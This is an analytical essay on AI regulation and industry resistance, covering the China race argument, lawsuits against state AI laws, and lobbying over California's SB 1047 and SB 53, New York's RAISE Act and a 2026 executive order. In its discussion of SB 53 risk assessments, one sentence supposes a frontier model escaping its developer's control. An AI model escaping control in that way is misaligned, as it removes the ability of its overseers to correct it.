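Harrington and colleagues tested regulators' forecasts but did not systematically test industry's. They also left out indirect costs such as abandoned investment and slower innovation, which AI companies complain about most. Their results are a good reason to doubt a high forecast of audit and paperwork costs, but they are little help in estimating how many useful models a licensing system would prevent.

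### Would a delay hand China the lead?

The second economic argument is that a safety review would help China overtake the United States. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden American developers with "European-style regulations". This argument has three premises: that the race is close, that review would delay American companies enough to matter, and that their Chinese competitors do not face a similar burden.

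By early 2025, Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones on at least some measures. Abiri cites a public ranking, based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During that time, no American law made developers wait for official approval, while China had rules on what companies had to do before launching a public chatbot. China might have caught up even faster without those rules, but the absence of mandatory review did not keep the American lead from shrinking.

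A close race also weakens the case for taking risks to stay ahead. Abiri argues that if China can catch up in months, the United States would accept lasting dangers for a brief advantage. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary product, but less so if AI begins to speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of disappearing. The 2024 figures cannot rule that out.

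The delay depends on what a company may do during the review. Suppose it releases four models in two years and each review takes 30 days. If its researchers keep working on the next model during each review, every release comes 30 days late, and the company is 30 days behind after two years. If the law bars it from using each new model in its own research until the model passes, and that research stops during each review, the delays add up to 120 days. Requiring a review before public release therefore damages the American position much less than requiring a licence to develop or use models internally.

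Abiri goes further and says that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation. Some of his evidence is weak. He presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also credits California's electric car rules with helping to create Tesla. Those rules rewarded companies for building the product the state wanted, whereas a safety review does not reward anyone for building a more capable model. His examples show that regulation and innovation can go together, but they don't show that AI review would cause no delay.

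His point about theft is more convincing. A hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, and a rival that copies a model can catch up without building its own. Checking whether a developer can secure its weights might delay a release slightly, but it might also help preserve the lead that opponents of review want to protect.

### China's own rules

China's binding rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, so the premise that Chinese companies face no similar burden was already wrong when David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, relied on it in January 2025. Sacks said President Biden's AI order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same ("Obviously not," he added), and he praised Trump for rescinding it.

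An April 2023 draft of those rules was stricter. It would have required advance approval for all generative AI services and set a standard for truthful output that developers could not realistically meet. The final version dropped both requirements and applied only to services for the public. Reuters called it "far less onerous" and linked the change to Beijing's wish to support the industry. Companies still had to file details of their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep their output in line with "core socialist values".

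China's first reviews were slow, and the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months. Officials then standardised the paperwork, and most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. A Chinese company launching a public chatbot thus faced a stricter check before release than any American state law on frontier models imposes.

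The comparison is limited because the two countries have different concerns. China's rules focus heavily on political content, and passing them does not show that anyone has checked whether a model can help build a weapon. The rules also leave companies free to develop models and use them internally. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, considers China's approach to AI strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth. Both can be right, because Beijing can strictly control what chatbots say while interfering little with how companies build them.

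China requires review before release, and its AI industry still advances quickly. An American system might not be as fast, because Chinese officials can change their demands with little fear that a court or legislature will overrule them. American critics of state power do not want their own government to have that freedom.

Fear of falling behind the other also gives each country a reason to relax its rules. Beijing softened its draft to help its companies compete, and American politicians cite Chinese competition when they oppose regulation. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation". An agreement that bound both countries would remove much of the excuse, but he notes that the governments that signed the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration on AI safety made only one firm commitment, which was to meet again.

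## Can industries defeat outside review in court?

An industry that fails to persuade legislators, the main audience for economic arguments, can still sue. American doctors did this over PSROs, the local bodies that reviewed care under Medicare and Medicaid. In 1975 they lost a challenge to an act of Congress but won the first round of a case against a federal agency. The same difference applies to AI companies today, because courts question an agency that stretches an old law much more closely than a legislature that passes a new one.

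### The right to practise

The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a smaller group than the AMA, fought PSROs after the AMA decided to cooperate. Its lawsuit made seven constitutional claims against the 1972 law. A three-judge federal court in Chicago dismissed the suit without a trial in *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons v. Weinberger* (1975). The Supreme Court affirmed that November without an opinion, according to Go Syfert's *Ass'n on Am. Physicians & Surgeons v. Mathews* (1975).

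The doctors mainly argued that review interfered with their right to practise, which they said the Fifth Amendment protected. Their best precedent was *Doe v. Bolton* (1973), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia rule requiring two other doctors to approve an abortion. The Chicago judges replied that Georgia had made it a crime to go ahead without approval. A doctor who disagreed with a PSRO could still operate, but the federal government would not pay. The law only provided "standards for the dispensation of Federal funds", and the judges held that a financial inducement to accept those standards was not coercion.

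A licence for AI models would leave companies no such choice, since they could not release a model to anybody without one. The government could copy the doctors' arrangement by buying only models that outsiders had reviewed. But the Pentagon litigation shows that a supplier may then accuse officials of punishing it for its opinions.

Even so, a developer would probably lose a claim based on liberty alone. For decades, courts have upheld business regulation that has a rational purpose, and the Supreme Court accepted medical licensing in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). The developer would have to show that it is irrational to check whether a model helps people make weapons. The payment condition made the doctors' case easy to dismiss, but the government would probably have won without it.

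The doctors also complained that terms such as "medically necessary" were too vague. The court thought doctors could understand them, and noted that the law imposed no criminal penalties for poor compliance and could not expel anyone from the profession. A law banning any model that was not "safe enough" would be easier to attack as vague, because a refusal could keep a company from releasing its product at all.

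The court also rejected the claim that PSROs would be biased because they wanted to keep their government contracts. PSROs were nonprofit bodies whose pay did not depend on what they decided, and doctors could get a hearing. The same reasoning would apply to private AI auditors if their fees did not depend on the verdict and developers could appeal.

### Old laws and new powers

The AMA had more success challenging an agency's regulation. In 1975 it sued HEW, the federal health department, for the first time. HEW had written a regulation, separate from the PSRO law, that required hospital committees to decide within one working day whether a Medicare or Medicaid patient needed to be in the hospital. If the committee said no, federal payment would stop a few days later.

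This rule was also only a condition of payment, but in *American Medical Association v. Weinberger* (1975) Judge Julius Hoffman looked at its practical effect. Frank Jirka, a urologist, testified that he had once admitted a patient with a kidney complaint that did not normally need hospital care, and that extensive tests found a brain tumour and a stomach cancer. He said he would not have admitted the patient under the new rule. Hoffman reasoned that if doctors turned patients away for fear of the committee, HEW was controlling medical practice, which the Medicare law forbade. He blocked the regulation until a full trial.

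Writing for the appeals court in *American Medical Association v. Weinberger*, Bauer (1975) upheld the order but did not decide whether the regulation was lawful. One of the three judges doubted that the doctors would win in the end. The AMA's main witness had conceded that a review held days or months after admission did not interfere with a doctor's work. An AI developer could similarly distinguish a yearly audit from a rule that delays a release.

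The victory delayed early review only briefly. By the end of the decade, PSROs routinely conducted it under a statute that Congress had written for the purpose.

The Supreme Court made agencies easier to challenge when it ended judges' deference to them in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), although judges may still give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently. Laboratories benefited from this change in 2025, when they defeated the FDA's rule on their tests.

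AI companies could benefit as well, because no federal statute gives an agency general power to approve models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is an obvious one to challenge, because it seemed to conflict with the Commerce Department's own earlier opinions. But the export-control statute exempts Commerce from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies. A company would have to argue that the department had acted wholly outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder.

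Congress can avoid the problem by stating clearly what an agency may do. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can still give officials discretion, and a law that says the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a dangerous model leaves judges little to interpret. The decision concerns federal agencies, so it does not help a company fighting California's SB 53.

### Is a licence censorship?

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which ban expression before it occurs. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a release licence resembles the approval that film boards once required. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and proved there that the law did not protect it.

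*Bernstein v. United States* is the favourite precedent of opponents of AI licensing. In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code (the text that programmers write) was speech, and later that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a divided appeals panel agreed, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

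The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger group never ruled. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeals decision. The original panel had also limited its reasoning to encryption source code, which cryptographers read and write to exchange ideas, and said it was not deciding that all software was expressive.

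Model weights are harder to defend on that basis because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, although researchers do study them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A test of whether a model can break into a network also targets what the model does.

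The law on a model's answers is less settled. Developers can argue that they shape what a chatbot says, much as an editor does, and that the public has a right to receive its answers. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Opponents can also cite Zhang (2024), who argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that competition between chatbots and other sources of information can correct much of the misinformation and bias, so licensing is a poor fit for these problems. This argument would help a company challenge a licence that depended on the content of its model's answers. It does little against a licence concerned only with cyberattacks and biological weapons, because competing information does not undo an attack. Zhang himself supports well-designed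 audits and transparency rules.

If courts did treat release as speech, the review procedure would matter a great deal. The June controls would do badly under *Freedman*, and even the FRONTIER Act's hearing could come after a model had gone offline. Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the *Freedman* rules for film because a judge would decide first.

Open-weight developers probably have the best speech claim because they want to publish their work, as Bernstein did. A company that keeps its model on its own servers is selling access to a service, so its claim is probably weaker.

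### Making companies speak

The AI industry's main free-speech case so far challenges a disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

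xAI argued that the law forced it to speak and took its property without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had made only general claims and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. The law does not require anyone to publish the data itself or a model's weights.

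MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail. One of the company's stronger arguments is that the law covers systems released before it passed, when developers could not have known that they would have to disclose anything. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court similarly ruled that a pesticide maker had no claim if it submitted data knowing that the government might publish it, but might have one if it had relied on a promise of secrecy. Rules for future models are therefore safer in court, especially if reviewers must keep what they see confidential.

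On appeal, California's attorney general argued that the state's AI disclosure law compels companies to disclose only facts that help customers choose a product, which courts treat as commercial speech and protect less strongly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's challenge on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position.

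Nine days earlier, the same court had given companies a better argument in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a climate disclosure case. By two votes to one, it distinguished facts about a company's own operations from predictions and from facts about other businesses, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The last column of the table shows how the same reasoning might apply to AI.

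| What California made companies disclose | The court's view | A similar duty for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | California may require it for now | Reporting a safety incident, or whether outsiders tested a model |
| Emissions by suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional | Reporting what customers do with a model |
| Climate-related financial risks | Probably unconstitutional, because it requires subjective predictions | Publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk |

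The example in the last row could help developers challenge SB 53, which requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that the chance of its model escaping control is as much a matter of judgement as the effect of climate change on a company's profits. California could answer that the law concerns the company's own product and lets the company choose its own methods and thresholds. It could also fall back on a narrower duty to report which tests the company ran and the results.

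A requirement to allow outside testing may be easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish a risk assessment. A company that gives an examiner access to its model does not have to express any opinion, and the examiner's conclusions are the examiner's own speech. The company could still object to the loss of its secrets.

### Overriding the states without Congress

A federal law can override state laws, but Congress has not passed one that does so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program.

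The order could start lawsuits but could not cancel a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat to withhold money resembles the condition the doctors fought in 1975, but Congress had set that condition in a statute. A state could argue that a president may not add conditions to money Congress has already provided.

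A federal statute can block a state law. In September 2026 a federal court struck down a New York law that would have charged energy producers $75 billion. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), the court held that the federal Clean Air Act already provided the exclusive system for regulating air pollution that crosses state lines. Opponents of state AI laws have no comparable federal act to rely on.

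On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement declaring that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to override state law. *Loper Bright* helps the states because a judge would not have to defer to the commission's view of its own powers.

Even without a federal AI law, companies can also sue by arguing that a state law burdens interstate commerce. Perault and Ramaswamy's complaint about costs that fall outside the state could support such a suit. But the Supreme Court made these suits hard to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law because several of the biggest frontier developers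 have their headquarters in California. New York and Illinois would find it harder to argue that their own companies bear the cost.

### Colorado's retreat

The task force has already had some influence in Colorado without winning a case. In 2024 the state passed the country's most comprehensive AI law, covering systems that help decide matters such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. It required developers and users of these systems to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", or results that disfavour people because of traits such as race or sex. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) lists the duties employers would have had, including setting up risk management programs, assessing each system's impact and reviewing it every year. These duties were mostly self-review, and no official would have approved a system before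 use.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the suit, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and did not rely on the president's order. It said that requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups pushed them to treat people differently by race and sex. The law also exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department called permission to discriminate.

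The exemption was probably easier to challenge than the law's basic approach. Federal employment law has restricted unintentional discrimination for decades, so Colorado could have defended that approach as familiar. Neither argument would help much against a frontier safety law, because testing whether an AI system would help with biological weapons does not involve sorting people by race or sex.

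Colorado never had to defend its law in court. On the day the Justice Department moved to join the case, Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed with xAI not to enforce the law for the time being. The judge approved the pause and the department's intervention within hours and suspended the case's deadlines, according to Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI had sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that relied mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

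Colorado might well have narrowed the law even without the lawsuits. Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original version, and legislators had already postponed it once. Employers had complained about it since 2024, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described Weiser as already sceptical. But the suits made waiting riskier, because the state would have had to defend a law that its own leaders doubted against both a wealthy company and the federal government.

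GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits the December order with helping to narrow laws in Utah and Texas as well as Colorado. The order did not stop Illinois from passing its audit law in July, and California kept AB 2013 in force by defending it. A lawsuit seems to work best as pressure on state leaders who already want to compromise.

Colorado changed its law before any court ruled, so the Justice Department can try the same argument against another state, which will have no decision to cite in its defense. The Federal Trade Commission's July proposal singled out Colorado's original law two months after Polis had signed the bill that repealed and replaced it, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In October the Justice Department merged its task force into a larger one that also handles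 criminal and foreign misuse of AI. The larger task force took over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

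## How do companies stop or weaken a rule?

Companies usually sue after a legislature or agency has acted, but most attempts to stop or weaken a rule begin while officials are still writing it. Much of this happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who watch it closely. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with anonymous experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers.

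The researchers showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Experts discussed agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies do this by shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by warning that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers later copy. Ordinary lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. Only four experts called donations and gifts important at the time.

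Influence over academics can be hard to recognise. Casper and colleagues report that a large majority of computer science academics have at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. But a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can also support researchers who sincerely agree with them, without paying anyone to change their mind.

The interview counts show which tactics experts had noticed but don't measure whether those tactics worked. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so no company gave its side. Even so, most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, in the sense that industry influence had produced a policy against the public interest. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using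 AI regulation against their competitors, the danger that critics of licensing stress.

Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private. *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025), a forum post that collects companies' positions, gives the same impression. Companies' public statements are therefore a poor guide to their influence. It is better to compare the text of a rule before and after they objected to it, although a change in the text does not prove who caused it.

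### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best-documented case. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required no permit, although some later accounts describe it as a licensing bill. Developers would have had to assess their own models and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would have had up to 30 days after release to file their first statement of compliance, so no official would have approved the model beforehand. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year from 2026.

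Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were especially vocal. Some of the opponents' objections were about real policy choices, such as whether to regulate the development of models or only their uses. The bill also had faults. Under the 16 May version, for example, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it.

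Other objections concerned provisions the bill did not contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compared critics' claims with the text. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have counted. Critics also said that developers would have to prove their models safe. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

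One disputed claim was more understandable because the bill's wording was unclear. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said the bill's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. A June amendment had exempted copies of a model, altered or not, that were outside the developer's control, but the requirement still mentioned "a covered model" without saying that the developer had to control it. Legislators fixed the wording in August.

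Anthropic instead proposed detailed changes. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it objected to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices and that its own safety policy had turned out to be ambiguous when staff first applied it to a product. It wanted each developer to decide what went into its safety plan and to publish the plan. The state could punish a company for lying about its plan or not following it, and if a catastrophe happened, a poor plan would count against the company in court.

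The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments on 15 August. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for an advocacy group that backed the bill. The table compares the bill before and after the amendments with SB 53, which became law a year later.

| | SB 1047 before 15 August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
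| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board, with an existing agency writing the rules | No new regulator |
| Main duty | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care", and no release at an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Fines before any harm | Yes | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Yes, for breaking disclosure duties or the company's own framework |
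| Outside audit | Yearly, with non-binding guidance for auditors | Yearly, with binding rules for auditors | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if lives are in imminent danger |

Legislators gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for. They removed the Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury and a rule on uniform pricing. But they kept the 72-hour deadline, the identity checks on large cloud-computing customers, and a catch-all category of harms that Anthropic had called vague. They also made the audits stricter. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but complained that the audits and the agency's rules still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred.

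Brookings thought the limit on enforcement significantly weakened the bill, and said it let the attorney general sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The final text was a little stronger. The limit applied to fines, so the attorney general could still have asked a judge to stop a violation. A violation that injured one person or damaged property would also have been enough for a fine.

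### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called for more evidence and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a company used its model for something risky. But he rejected the idea of waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

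A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which again covers only the largest models and also exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. It takes no more account of how customers use a model than SB 1047 did. If the narrow coverage had been his main concern, the second bill should have troubled him more than the first. But its duties are much lighter, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to him than he implied in his message.

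SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the yearly audit and the checks on cloud customers. It also lowered the penalties. SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For the cheapest model it covered, which cost about $100 million to train, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

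SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal than to SB 1047. It lets companies choose what their safety plans contain, punishes them for breaking their own promises, requires incident reports within 15 days, and creates no new regulator. But Anthropic had also proposed that a developer with a poor plan share liability after a catastrophe, as a substitute for stricter rules beforehand. SB 53 omits this, so injured people would have to rely on ordinary liability law, and developers got the lighter enforcement without the added liability meant to balance it.

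Lobbying is only one possible reason. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, for advice on frontier AI. Their 2025 report strongly favoured transparency, and Wiener drew on it when he wrote SB 53. He also needed a bill that the same governor would sign, so the veto shaped the new text whether or not lobbying caused it.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included some of the provisions that California had just lost. The bill banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or narrow it.

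In New York, a governor can sign a bill after legislators promise to pass agreed changes in the next session. Governor Hochul did this in December 2025, about a week after President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The changes removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a test based on a company's spending on computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

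Legislators kept some of their bill. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that Anthropic tried and failed to lengthen in California in 2024. The final deal also added an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Others besides the companies pressed for a text closer to California's. Hochul could reasonably want the same duties in both states, and the president's order gave her another reason to avoid a fight. Because all these pressures favored the same changes, it is impossible to tell from the text alone how much the companies contributed.

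### A call to the president

Companies with access to the president can sometimes stop a rule much faster. In May 2026 the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials cancelled the ceremony on 21 May, about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying in (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). The draft order would have let developers voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models.

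David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning. He had attended official briefings on the order earlier in the week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). He now warned that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

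Reports disagree on who else persuaded Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation also came later, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The evidence for Sacks's role is stronger, though Trump may have needed little persuading, since one of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation".

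The industry was divided. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the voluntary scheme. Semafor added that OpenAI was also promoting state regulation, and that the White House had given it permission despite having threatened states that passed AI laws it opposed.

Trump signed an order nearly identical to the draft on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only two notable changes. The longest period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the agencies designing the scheme had to consult the Secretary of Commerce instead of the head of an agency under him. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, so they got most of the cut they sought. But the government would still set the standard for which models the scheme covered and help choose which companies got early access. Sean Cooksey,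 a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had "lost the war" despite winning a battle over the delay.

The cut from 90 days also mattered less than some headlines suggested, because the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not require developers to offer any access. The access period comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners", whereas Gulf News described it as coming before public release.

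Nobody has fully explained why Trump changed his mind within 12 days. Part of his movement wanted more regulation. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters urged him to require testing and approval of powerful models. Kahn reported a poll of Republican voters in which 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The poll's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

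Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without a settled process, the government would improvise in a crisis and probably go too far. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models less than three weeks later, even though Trump had signed the AI executive order by then. The order's disclaimer rules out any mandatory licence, but it begins "Nothing in this section", so it did not limit the Commerce Department's power over exports. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes that the May draft also ruled out licensing. Signing that draft on time would therefore have given Anthropic no better protection.

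### Overriding the states

Companies that want fewer state laws can also ask the federal government to block them. Their biggest attempt began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, and some tried to save it by shortening it to five years. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, the compromise collapsed, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

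Several of the largest technology companies had lobbied for the ban, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. A second attempt, to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, failed in December 2025. Trump issued an order against state laws within days.

The White House has also intervened before a state passed a bill. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate to oppose HB 286, calling the bill unfixable. The bill, proposed by a Republican legislator, would mainly have required large developers to publish plans for handling serious risks and protecting children. It was similar to California's law and much less strict than a licensing requirement, but it did not pass.

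Utah's legislature has a large Republican majority, so a warning from a Republican White House probably mattered more there than it would have in California. The letter shows pressure from the president's staff but does not establish that any company asked for it. Sacks, then still Trump's adviser, had long held similar views. Companies may not need to lobby a state if people who share their views already work in the White House.

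### Money in elections

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In November, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act, the network chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the bill and was running for Congress.

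In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Some advertisements against Bores attacked his earlier work for the data company Palantir, so voters did not always learn what the dispute was about.

Election results do not fully measure what this spending achieved, because a legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may quietly drop a bill, leaving no record of that decision. But the threat of such advertising evidently did not work everywhere, since Illinois adopted the country's first audit law for frontier developers during the 2026 campaign.

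### A definition that let employers out

A rule can also fail after it passes if its definitions are narrow. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires an independent audit for race and sex bias before an employer uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The law covered tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city agency that wrote the rules received so many comments from businesses and campaigners that it postponed enforcement until July 2023. The agency's final definition covered a tool only if the employer relied on the tool's score alone, gave the score more weight than any other factor, or used it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose managers considered the score alongside several other factors could decide that the law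 did not apply.

A team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked 391 employers and found that only 18, or about 5 percent, had published audit reports and 13 had published notices to candidates. The others did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Outsiders could not tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, which made enforcement very difficult.

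In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Weak enforcement therefore explains part of the low compliance, so lobbying for a narrow definition was not the only cause.

Letting companies judge for themselves whether a law applies could cause less trouble with frontier models, because computing power and revenue are easier to check than how much weight a manager gives to a score. But a rule that applies only when a developer decides its own model is dangerous would have the same weakness as Local Law 144.

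### Europe's code of practice

Companies began lobbying in Europe before the AI Act was final. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing thresholds, so that the strictest duties would cover fewer models. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. In 2023, senior members of the European Commission held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI with the industry.

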